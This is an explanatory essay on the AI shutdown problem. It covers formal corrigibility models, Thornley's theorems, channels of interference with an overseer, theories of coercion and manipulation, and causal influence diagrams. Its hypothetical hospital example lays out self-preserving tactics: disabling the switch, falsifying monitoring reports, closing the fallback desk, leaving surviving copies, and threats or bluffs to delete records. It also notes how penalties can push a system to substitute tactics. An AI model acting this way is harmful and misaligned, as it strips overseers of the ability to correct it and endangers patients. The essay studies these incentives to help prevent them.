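# Controlling the shutdown button versus shaping the overseer's decision to press it

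## The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is how to build AI systems that do useful work and do not resist when people decide to turn them off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed it as a small formal puzzle about an agent with a shutdown button, and Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, restated it for decision theorists. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests AI agents by inserting shutdown requests into recorded runs of ordinary tasks, still uses the definition from these two papers.

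In this literature, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. For example, software that orders drugs for a hospital is an agent if it reads stock levels and prescriptions and decides on its own what to buy. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it may observe. The overseer is the person or body entitled to decide whether the agent shuts down.

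Theorists usually represent an agent's goal with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. Because actions rarely have certain outcomes, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 expects $55 on average. The house offers to cut the top prize to $90 and raise the chance of winning it to three quarters. The new gamble is worth $70 on average, so the gambler accepts the smaller prize in exchange for better odds. Much of the mathematics below involves the same trade, except that the uncertain event is whether the shutdown button is pressed.

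The shutdown problem does not arise for most software. Thornley observes that whether the game-playing system MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want, because MuZero does not represent the fact that people could stop it and cannot prevent them. The problem begins with agents capable enough to make plans that account for the button. Soares and colleagues list some options such an agent would have: disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

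Soares et al. (2015) call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. At a minimum, a corrigible system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off and does not manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems. They study shutdown, a crude form of correction, because it fits in a small model.

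### Why almost any goal favours staying on

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games against good players. The robot can win no more games once it is unplugged, so futures in which that happens score badly, and maximising expected utility gives it a subgoal of staying plugged in. The robot doesn't need to fear death to acquire this subgoal, and nothing in its utility function penalises hurting the person who reaches for the plug.

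The same reasoning applies to fetching coffee or ordering drugs, which is why philosophers call self-preservation a convergent instrumental goal, a means to a very wide range of ends. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by assuming we know nothing about the agent's goals. If its utility function is drawn at random, a convergent instrumental goal is one that the agent will more likely than not have reason to pursue.

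*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in certain Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. In a simplified case, a patient agent can either shut down or settle for good in any one of three other states, and there is no reason to think its reward function favours any of the four. The chance that shutting down is best is then one in four, and it falls as the number of other states grows. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends this argument to trained systems. Of all the goals that fit an agent's training equally well, a fraction n/(n+1) lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation, where n grows with the number of states it could keep returning to while it stays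 on.

These results depend on how the modeller represents shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that agents in such models avoid any state that leads only to itself, and shutdown is usually modelled as such a state. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, so showing that staying on serves one goal doesn't show that it best serves the whole set. He also rejects the assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably leave an albino snake alone too. Both points weaken the inference that a behaviour is likely because it is useful for most goals. But the formal work on shutdown relies only on a conditional claim, which neither point affects. If an agent's utility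 function gives no weight to the overseer's decision, and running on would achieve more than stopping, then the agent has something to gain by staying on.

### The model of Soares and colleagues

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes either a press (Pr) or no press (¬Pr). The agent then takes a second action, a₂. Its first action can affect the probability of a press, p(Pr; a₁). It chooses a₁ to maximize expected utility, taking into account how it will choose a₂.

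The agent has two utility functions. U_N is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want from normal operation, and it may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down: after a press the agent gets c_high if it shuts down and a smaller amount, c_low, if it does not. The obvious combination, U, equals U_N when nobody presses and U_S when somebody does. Soares and colleagues set five requirements, or desiderata, for any such U:

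1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives no incentive to press the button or otherwise cause a press.
4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Researchers still use the list as a checklist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for making any goal corrigible. It claims that the method meets every item except the one about subagents, and it adds an extension for that one.

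Whether the simple combination meets the requirements turns on c_high. Write v_N(a₁) for the utility the agent ends up with after a₁ if nobody presses. Soares and colleagues compare a default action a* with what they call a manipulative action, a⁻, which does worse by U_N but makes a press less likely:

v_N(a*) > v_N(a⁻) and p(Pr; a*) > p(Pr; a⁻).

Let χ be the cost of interfering, v_N(a*) − v_N(a⁻), and δ the amount by which a⁻ lowers the probability of a press. Their Theorem 1 is that there exists a threshold ζ such that, whenever c_high < ζ, the agent's expected utility is higher with a⁻ than with a*. The proof supplies one:

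ζ = v_N(a⁻) − p(¬Pr; a*) · χ / δ.

Interference benefits the agent only in the share δ of cases where it prevents a press. In those cases the agent gets v_N(a⁻) instead of c_high. In all the cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway, the agent wastes χ by interfering. The gain and the waste cancel when c_high = ζ.

Some illustrative numbers, which do not come from the paper, show the threshold at work. Let the default action be worth 10 if nobody presses, with a 0.5 chance of a press. Interfering costs 1, so a⁻ is worth 9, and it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Then δ = 0.4 and ζ = 9 − 0.5 × 1 / 0.4 = 7.75. Add an action a⁺ that also costs 1 but raises the chance of a press to 0.9. The expected utilities are:

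| c_high | Default a* | a⁻ (press less likely) | a⁺ (press more likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | **11.7** |

When shutting down is worth only 5, the agent accepts a loss to stay on, but when it is worth 12, the agent does so to get itself switched off. By Theorem 2, U is higher for a⁺ than for the default above a second threshold (10.25 with these numbers). Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get the programmers to press it.

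For this small model, they suggest setting c_high equal to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, here 10. Neither branch is then worth steering towards. But the margin for error depends on χ, the utility the agent loses by interfering. When χ falls from 1 to 0.1, the safe range for c_high narrows from 7.75–10.25 to 9.775–10.025. The balance is harder still to keep when the agent's prospects change as it operates. They try to deal with this through utility indifference, a scheme that adjusts the compensation to match.

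The definition of a⁻ consists only of two inequalities. Soares and colleagues give two examples of such an action, deceiving the programmers and physically preventing them from pressing the button, and the theorem treats both alike. Suppose the drug-ordering system can either send its overseer a falsely reassuring report or disable the switch. If each option sacrifices one unit of utility and lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, they count as the same action in the theorem. In practice, sending a false report may well sacrifice less utility than disabling the switch, and χ captures that difference. But the formula has no term for whether the overseer decided against shutdown or tried to shut the system down and found that nothing happened.

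The inequalities also do not identify manipulation in the ordinary sense, as the paper concedes. An agent might put extra effort into making a new subagent corrigible, and programmers who see this might reasonably become less inclined to press the button. Because the action takes extra effort and lowers the probability of a press, it has the form of a⁻, even though the programmers have learned something true. Some manipulative actions, meanwhile, do not have this form.

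### Thornley's three options

Thornley drops the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility and works directly with its preferences. He notes that talk of an agent's preferences can be shorthand for the agent behaving as if it had them. He considers a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three options. It can Leave the button alone and expect a press with probability g, try to Prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to Cause one, which raises it to h, where 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise it carries on. By definition, the agent's choice affects the probabilities of these two outcomes but not what happens after either.

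The agent compares lotteries, meaning probability distributions over whole courses of events. Call the lottery it predicts after a press P and the one it predicts without a press U (here a lottery and not a utility function). The theorem covers agents that meet six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence.** Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
- **Backward Induction.** It predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses the prediction to choose now.
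- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** It is indifferent between courses of events that differ only in which option it took in a shutdown-influencing state.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between parts of a lottery that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity.** If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
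- **Better Chances.** It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Thornley's First Theorem is that any such agent reliably chooses Prevent in shutdown-influencing states where it prefers a predicted U to the corresponding P, and reliably chooses Cause where it prefers P to U. The main idea of the proof is that, given the indifference conditions, the agent faces the same P and the same U whichever option it takes. Its three options then differ only in the probability of a press, which is f, g or h, and an agent that prefers U takes the option with the smallest probability. With the earlier example's probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it takes the option with 0.1.

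Thornley's Second Theorem makes it unlikely that a useful agent with complete preferences would lack a preference between U and P. An agent's preferences are complete if it can rank any two lotteries or count them as equal. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer and can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long run, the agent can lack a preference in at most six.

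Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes how widely it applies. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to, so its preferences given a command differ from its preferences without one. Similarly, he argues, an agent can learn from a shutdown request that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent to having defied one. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation once a request has been made. Thornley had considered training this kind of aversion into agents, but doubted that anyone could verify that it was general or strong enough. Thorstad replies that agents need this training only if they are otherwise disposed to resist. His reply applies mainly after the overseer has made a request, though, and an agent that would honour any request may still gain by making sure the overseer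 never makes one.

"Preventing" a button press covers many different actions. Thornley's examples include hiding behaviour that people would dislike, dissuading them with misleading arguments, making promises or threats, setting up a decoy button, and creating versions of itself that do not respond to the real one. The theorem represents all of these in the same way, as a press with probability f. This generality is useful for showing that an incentive exists, but less useful to an engineer, who has to remove the incentive or block the means, and the means differ. A tamper-proof switch defeats the decoy but does nothing about misleading arguments. More generally, a design that stops an AI system from interfering with the button may not stop it from influencing the person who decides whether to press it.

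## What the AI changes: the switch, the overseer's beliefs, or the cost of shutting down

To distinguish these two kinds of interference, a model must separate the request to shut down from the shutdown itself. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses such a model. An AI system makes a first decision, D₁. The human then requests shutdown or doesn't (H), and the system makes a second decision, D₂, about whether to comply. S records whether the system has shut down, and U measures how good the outcome is for the human. The paper's example is a chat bot trained by its designers to keep people talking for as long as possible. The bot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or it might receive the request, open a new chat window and carry on.

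Carey and Everitt distinguish D₂, the system's decision whether to comply, from S, whether it shuts down, because either complying or shutting down can happen without the other. A system may decide to comply but fail to shut down because it earlier started helper programs that take no orders, and it counts as shut down only when they have stopped too. If someone pulls the plug, the system shuts down regardless of what it decides.

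The shutdown request itself has causes. Let V_run be the true value of continued running to the humans affected, and V_stop the true value of shutdown to them. An overseer who knows both values requests shutdown when V_stop is higher than V_run. (Carey and Everitt call a human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever it is needed, and perhaps more often.) Real overseers have to act on estimates of the two values.

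An AI system that gains from staying on can therefore intervene at several points on Carey and Everitt's chain from D₁ to U, though the channel names used here are not theirs. Through the mechanism channel, the system stops a decision to shut down from taking effect, for instance by disabling the switch or running a copy elsewhere. Through the belief channel, it changes the overseer's estimates of V_run and V_stop without changing the values themselves, for instance by hiding a fault. Through the payoff channel, it changes V_run or V_stop. An overseer who would have shut the system down yesterday can then have good reason not to do so today, even though the switch works and the overseer's estimates are correct.

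A system can work through the payoff channel either by becoming more useful, which raises V_run, or by making its absence more harmful, which lowers V_stop. The exit cost is the loss humans suffer if the system shuts down, given what it has done so far. If zero stands for a neutral level of welfare, the exit cost is −V_stop. Carey and Everitt point out that a system that obeys every request, and whose user asks for shutdown whenever it is needed, can still avoid shutdown by making itself "indispensable". They add a separate requirement, caution, to rule that out.

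### Four things the drug-ordering system could do

Suppose the hospital's drug-ordering system has a fault with probability 0.3, say a tendency to confuse two strengths of the same drug. Normally the overseer learns of the fault. Keeping the system running is worth +4 to humans if it is sound and −15 if it is faulty. Shutdown is worth 0, because staff can still place orders by phone through a manual ordering desk. The AI system gets 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it doesn't, with a deduction for anything it does to stay on. It has to choose what to do before anyone knows whether there is a fault. The numbers are illustrative and come from no cited paper.

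| What the system does | Channel | Cost to the system | Chance it keeps running | Expected payoff to the system | Expected payoff to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | none | 0 | 0.7 | 7 | +2.8 |
| Disables the switch | mechanism | 1 | 0.97 | 8.7 | −1.25 |
| Conceals the fault | belief | 2 | 1 | 8 | −1.7 |
| Closes the manual desk | payoff | 1 | 1 | **9** | −1.7 |

If the system does its job, it runs in the seven cases out of ten where it is sound, and the overseer switches it off in the other three. Humans get 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average.

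If the AI disables the switch, pressing it works only one time in ten. The overseer still learns of the fault and presses the switch, but the system now runs with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Humans lose 15 each time a faulty system keeps running, so their expected payoff falls to 2.8 − 0.27 × 15 = −1.25.

Concealment here means altering the monitoring reports in advance so that they look clean whatever happens. The overseer sees a clean report, takes the system to be sound and leaves it on. Humans get 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 15 = −1.7. The concealment works only if the overseer is wrong about the reporting as well as the system's condition. If they knew that the reports always came out clean, a clean report would give them no information, their estimate of V_run would be −1.7, and they would press the button.

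Closing the manual desk requires no deception. The system might cancel the phone contracts with the suppliers or reassign the desk's staff. Shutting the system down would then leave wards without drugs, an outcome worth −20 to humans. When the fault comes to light, the overseer compares this with the −15 from leaving the faulty system on, and leaves it on. That is the right decision given the choice they face, because pressing whenever there is a fault would leave humans with an expected 2.8 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2, which is worse than −1.7. Closing the desk has left humans 4.5 worse off in expectation than ordinary work would, and the overseer cannot use the button to undo that loss.

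Concealment and closing the manual desk leave humans equally badly off, since in both cases the system runs whether it is faulty or not. Telling the overseer the truth about the fault and the reports would defeat the concealment at once, but it wouldn't help at the hospital with no manual desk, where the overseer already knows the truth.

The payoff channel usually works only if the overseer knows the truth. If the system closed the desk and nobody noticed, the overseer would press the button after discovering the fault, and the system would end up with 7 − 1 = 6, less than it gets for ordinary work. It therefore does better to announce the closure. Measures that make AI systems more honest or overseers better informed counter the belief channel but not the payoff channel, which they may even strengthen.

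Raising the exit cost helps the system only once the cost passes 15, the harm a faulty system does by running. Beyond that point, the system stays on every time. Suppose the system only half closes the desk, so that shutdown is worth −12. An informed overseer still presses, because −12 is better than −15. The system gets 6, the same as with no exit cost, and humans get 2.8 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8. The system therefore has no reason to stop at an exit cost below 15, even though a cost that small already hurts humans.

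Given the ranking in the table, penalising one kind of bad behaviour at a time can lead the system to choose another. Its best act is closing the desk, which beats ordinary work by 2. If designers add a penalty of 3 for that, the system disables the switch instead, which beats ordinary work by 1.7. If they penalise that too, it conceals the fault, for a gain of 1. Soares and colleagues object to such penalties more generally, because an agent penalised for deception still has an incentive to look for some exotic way of changing the programmers' beliefs that its definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding penalties to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, and argue that designers should aim for a system that never runs the search. The example in the table has only three acts to penalise, but with definitions as imperfect as real ones, the system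 could find further substitutes.

### Usefulness and dependence

A system can also keep itself running by becoming more useful. If the drug-ordering system doesn't close the manual desk, it can spend 1 on having a pharmacist confirm each order that a detected fault might affect. Running is then worth +1 to humans even when the system is faulty, and shutting it down is worth 0, so an informed overseer leaves it on. The system gets 10 − 1 = 9, the same as from closing the desk, but humans get 2.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 instead of −1.7.

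So the system's own payoff gives it no reason to prefer one project to the other, and the overseer's decision doesn't reveal which it chose. That decision depends on the margin V_run − V_stop. For a faulty system, both projects turn the margin from −15 into a positive number, +1 with the pharmacist and +5 with the closed desk. Human welfare depends on the levels of V_run and V_stop, which can't be read from the margin. A hospital that measured its drug-ordering system by how much worse things would be without it would rate the system that closed the desk higher.

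The obvious way to separate usefulness from dependence is to compare the value of shutdown now with the value it would have had if the system had kept to ordinary work. In the pharmacist case both are 0. With the closed desk they are −20 and 0. We can stipulate these values for an invented hospital, but they are much harder to measure in a real one, partly because ordinary work can create dependence too. If the system is good at its job, the hospital may stop training people to order by hand, and the staff who know how will leave. Suppose the value of shutdown gradually falls to −8 although nobody has closed the desk. The overseer still presses the button when there is a fault, but humans now expect 2.8 − 0.3 × 8 = 0.4, so most of the system's benefit is gone.

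Some systems have a high exit cost from the day they start work. Carey and Everitt mention that abruptly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous. They write that shutdown would ideally mean that the agent stops influencing the world and hands control back responsibly. Such a handover directly lowers the exit cost. For example, a drug-ordering system that restored the manual desk before it stopped would make V_stop 0 again. But the system has to do useful work while shutting down, and an agent rewarded only for running has nothing to gain from that work.

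A system's usefulness can also lead the overseer to tolerate harm. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Even a well-informed human might let it continue because it does good on balance. The overseer's only instrument is the button, which can't stop the manipulation without also stopping the cure. In the hospital example, a sound system is worth +4, so it could do nearly 4 units of unrelated harm before an overseer comparing the two options would want it off.

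### Borderline cases

Some acts are hard to assign to a channel. Suppose a system leaves the shutdown button working but locks the door to the button's room, so the overseer decides to press it and can't reach it. In Carey and Everitt's notation, the classification depends on what H stands for. If H is the physical press, the system never disobeys, because it would shut down if a press occurred, and the failure is that the human didn't make a request when one was needed. But the locked door leaves the overseer's beliefs and values unchanged, so it would be odd to group it with the false report. If H is the decision to press, the locked door belongs in the mechanism channel with the dead switch. If the door holds nine times in ten and locking it lowers the system's payoff by 1, the payoffs are the same as for the disabled switch, 8.7 and −1.25.

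An overseer who has been blocked from shutting the system down a few times may stop trying. The logs will then show no attempted shutdowns, exactly as they would if the overseer were content with the system.

A surviving copy is a clearer case. The overseer presses the button, the original stops, and a duplicate on another server continues to order drugs. Since S covers subagents, no shutdown has happened, and the system has used the mechanism channel. It will often use the belief channel at the same time, because an overseer who thinks the shutdown succeeded has no reason to look for the duplicate. Telling the overseer about the duplicate would let them decide again but wouldn't by itself stop it, so both interventions need a remedy.

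Suppose the system warns the overseer that shutting it down will trigger a script that deletes the hospital's prescription records, at a loss of 20 to patients. If the script exists, the threat belongs to the payoff channel, because V_stop has fallen from 0 to −20. The overseer of a faulty system then faces the same choice as with the closed desk. If there is no script, the threat is a bluff and belongs to the belief channel, because V_stop is still 0 and only the overseer's estimate of it has changed. The overseer hears the same words and makes the same choice in both cases. An engineer can defeat the bluff by searching the servers and finding no script, but a real script has to be disarmed.

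Carrying out the real threat requires something that outlasts the system. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, a script that acts on the system's behalf could count as a subagent that hasn't stopped. An overseer who can shut down everything, including the script, faces no exit cost, whereas a closed desk leaves nothing like the script to switch off. Threats can also target the overseer personally, as in the blackmail experiments with language models described later.

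The channel through which a system stays on doesn't settle whether it has done anything wrong. Suppose the hospital itself closed the manual desk last year to save money, and a newly appointed overseer doesn't know. When the fault appears and the overseer is about to press the button, the system correctly points out that there is no desk to fall back on. Pressing would have done patients 20 units of harm and leaving the system on does 15, so the warning spares them 5. By definition, the system has used the belief channel, since it stays on by changing what the overseer believes, but it would be absurd to want it to keep quiet.

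Someone can manipulate others while saying only true things, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* recounts a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. James stands to inherit a fortune from Jacques, and knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist. He gives Jacques rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques is persuaded and kills himself, as James had hoped. Gorin regards this as manipulation, even though James offered only good reasons.

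In a milder case with the same structure, the drug-ordering system could mention the cost of shutdown only when that cost is high. Every statement would be true, but an overseer who took silence to mean the cost was about average would press the button too seldom. An overseer who knew the pattern would infer from silence that the cost was low. Carey and Everitt list withholding information, as this system would, alongside threats and deception among the ways an agent might avoid shutdown.

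### Threats, offers and manipulation

Whether the payoff channel counts as manipulation affects what designers ask for. Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility can permit the closed desk, since nobody has deceived the overseer and the switch works.

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, "unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options"; it corrupts the way the person decides. By that standard, concealment is manipulation, but closing the desk is closer to coercion, because it removes an option without corrupting the overseer's reasoning. The more recent accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that tie manipulation to reasons support the same distinction. Massimo Renzo, for example, holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons. An overseer who keeps a faulty system on because the alternative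 is worse is responding adequately to their reasons.

But philosophers have not agreed on Raz's line. The same entry covers accounts on which manipulation can be a kind of pressure, such as making things worse for someone who won't do what the manipulator wants. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes it plain to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver reserve "coercion" for incentives so strong that no rational person could be expected to resist. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, attributes to Joel Rudinow a conception that involves manoeuvring another person into a situation with very limited options, which fits the closed desk fairly well. Carey and Everitt classify threats as manipulation. A specification that includes the rule "the system must not manipulate its overseer" therefore leaves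 open whether the system may close the desk.

Coercion is the more natural concept to apply, and modern discussion of it starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry gives his conditions in simplified form, and the deletion threat satisfies them if it succeeds. The system aims to keep the overseer from pressing the button, and tells them that if they press, the system will bring about something that makes pressing less desirable to them than not pressing. The overseer finds this credible and doesn't press, partly to make the threatened consequence less likely.

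The closed desk fails these conditions early on. The system doesn't need to propose anything, and by the time the overseer thinks about the button, the system has nothing left to do to them. Joel Feinberg's account, in the same entry, fits better in one respect. His coercer has "actively intervened" in the victim's options and can prevent the victim from both refusing the demand and escaping the harm. Before the system acted, the overseer could have had a faulty system switched off and still had drugs on the wards, but afterwards they can't have both. Yet Feinberg also requires a threat, which the system doesn't need to make.

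What divides threats from offers is a baseline. "Your money or your life" is robbery in a back alley, and from a pharmaceutical company it may be an offer that saves the customer. The words have the same logical form in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the proposal compares with what the person would otherwise have had. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, sets out a version of the test due to Hillel Steiner. Let *a* be how desirable it is for someone to go along with a proposal, *b* how desirable it is not to, and *n* how desirable things would have been had nobody made the proposal. Then it is:

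- an offer if a > b = n;
- a threat if n > a > b;
- a "throffer", a mixture of the two, if a > n > b.

The hospital's numbers for a faulty system fit these patterns. Going along means leaving the system on. Under the deletion threat, *a* is −15, *b* is −20, and *n* is 0, because the overseer would have pressed the button without the threat. These values fit the pattern for a threat. The pharmacist's check is an offer, with *a* = 1 and *b* = *n* = 0. A system that introduced the check and also armed the script would be making a throffer, because *a* > *n* > *b* (1 > 0 > −20). Stevens thinks the criteria are wrong as they stand, because an offer can be so unattractive that refusing it is better than accepting, which makes *b* greater than *a*. The objection doesn't affect these cases, because the overseer always does better by going along.

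With the closed desk, the answer depends on the starting point. If we start before the system closed it, *n* is 0 and the pattern is that of a threat, though the system never made one. If we start the day after, the hospital has no drugs without the system, so *n* is −20, and −15 > −20 = −20 is the pattern of an offer. The system then appears to be generously providing a service that the hospital badly needs.

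Nozick saw that baselines can conflict in this way. In his example, a slave-owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's normal day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick's solution is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the one without beatings. Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline throughout. For him, a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces them if it leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. To apply his account to the hospital, we first have to settle whether the hospital was entitled to keep its manual desk.

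Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, tries to explain coercion without appealing to rights and wrongs. He allows that the slave-owner makes a genuine offer, but says that an offer can still coerce. An offer is coercive when the person would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point and the party making the offer actively prevents them from having it. His main example involves two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach and the next day offers him a miserable job as an alternative to starvation. The other happens to find the man and makes him the same offer first. Both exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because the kidnapper stranded him there.

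Zimmerman's account distinguishes two hospitals that look identical to the overseer. The system is like the kidnapper if it closed the desk, and at worst like the other owner if the hospital closed it. He also gives a pair of cases that are even closer. He is inclined to think that a man who quietly corners the market in penicillin and charges an infected customer an outrageous price coerces the customer, while someone whose stock happens to survive an accident that destroys all the rest only exploits. In another case, someone removes the life-jacket from a non-swimmer's boat and, when it capsizes, demands the non-swimmer's life savings for a rescue. Closing the desk has the same structure, and there too the system acts before anyone knows whether there will be an emergency.

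The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on coercion suggests that the dispute with Zimmerman may be largely verbal, since the coercion in his cases seems to lie in whatever blocked the better alternative and not in the later offer. By the time a fault appears and an overseer has to decide whether to shut the system down, the system may be behaving impeccably, and an auditor who reads only that day's exchanges will find true statements and prompt service. To detect coercion, the auditor has to find out who removed the overseer's better alternative.

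Joan McGregor, in the same entry, thinks a stronger party coerces a weaker one when the weaker depends on it, it can influence whether some serious evil befalls the weaker, and it takes advantage of that position. How the dependence arose doesn't matter. On her view, a system that the hospital has slowly come to rely on could coerce its overseer without having closed anything. This case is harder to guard against because there is no single act to forbid, and Zimmerman's test would miss it if the dependence grew by itself.

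Zimmerman also describes two prosecutors who each bring a serious charge and then offer a plea bargain for a lesser one. One believes he can prove the serious charge, while the other knows his case is weak and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into accepting. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second coerces the defendant, which would make intention part of the definition of coercion, at least in some cases. In the hospital case, the corresponding question is whether the system closed the desk in order to stay on.

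In the original example, the system closes the desk only because of the effect on the overseer's decision, since closing it costs 1 and brings the system nothing else. But suppose the system also earned 1.5 for the money it saved on staff. Like the prosecutor with the strong case, it would then act the same way without that effect. Even if the overseer pressed just as often, closing the desk would give the system 7 + 1.5 − 1 = 7.5, which is more than 7. When the fault appeared, the overseer would still be choosing between −15 and −20.

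## Causal influence diagrams and the test for an incentive to control something

Whether a system closes the desk in order to stay on depends on whether the higher exit cost is a means to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this that doesn't require looking inside the system. The test uses a graph of causes and effects, marked with what the system chooses and what it maximises, to check whether the choice affects the reward through a given variable, here the exit cost. It assumes only that the system is good at getting what it maximises.

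### Nodes, arrows and functions

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph whose nodes are variables, such as whether the manual desk is open, and whose arrows never form a loop. It has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually drawn as a square, stands for something the agent chooses. A utility node, often drawn as a diamond, stands for what the agent maximises. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises their expected sum. Every other variable is a chance node, which Everitt and colleagues call a structure node.

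An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means the variable at the arrow's start can directly affect the one at its end. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. A drug-ordering system that can read its own fault log before acting has an information link from the fault to its decision.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do once its designers have trained it to maximise something. For these predictions, the arrows must represent causes and effects, which older influence diagrams did not always require.

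A structural causal influence model (SCIM) gives each node in the graph, except the decision, a structural function. This is a rule that computes the node's value from the nodes that point to it and a random term for whatever the graph leaves out. The agent's policy is the rule for the decision. Once the agent has a policy, the model determines the probability of every outcome. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

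With such a model we can also work out what would happen if someone set a variable by hand. The operation do(X = x) replaces X's structural function with the constant x. All the other functions stay the same, so the change can affect variables downstream of X but not those upstream. For example, the overseer pressing the button is strong evidence that the drug-ordering system is faulty, but if a cleaner leans on the button, the system is no more likely to be faulty.

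### The definition

A single decision can have many effects. When the drug-ordering system closes the desk, it raises the exit cost and also pays 1, and a test for incentives has to isolate one of these effects. Everitt and colleagues do so with a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}, which takes two steps:

1. Work out the value X would have had if the agent had chosen some alternative d. This value is X_d.
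2. Return to what the agent actually chose, force X to that value, and see what utility results.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who can put a lecture online. This affects test results both directly and by changing how many students attend. If the lecturer has not put the lecture online, the nested counterfactual is the test result we would see if it stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

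An agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on X, given what it observes when deciding, if for every optimal policy

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

The agent has an ICI on X if, under every optimal policy, resetting X alone to the value it would have had under some other choice d would change the agent's expected reward. Carey and colleagues specify that one such d is enough. In causal inference, this change in expected reward is called a natural indirect effect.

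The definition replaced a looser one from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), under which an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable it would gain from being able to set. Carey and colleagues objected that every chess program would then count as having such an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, including programs whose moves could never bring that about. The nested counterfactual avoids this because X_d can differ from X only if the agent's decision affects X.

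### The graphical test

Calculating an ICI requires the whole model, but the graph alone shows whether one is possible. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph admits an ICI on X if at least one model with that graph has one. They prove in Theorem 18 that a graph with a single decision admits an ICI on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

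An incentive to control X requires a path from the decision through X to utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent chooses, so resetting it to X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to utility, then changing X doesn't affect utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so the agent has no incentive to control X.

For the converse, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each node on the path copies the node before it, and every node off the path is 0. The agent does best by choosing 1, which gives it a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had had the agent chosen 0, the utility would drop to 0. So the agent has the incentive in at least one model with that graph.

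Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so a path runs from the decision through the opinions to the reward. The system may therefore gain by changing those opinions. For instance, it could show posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

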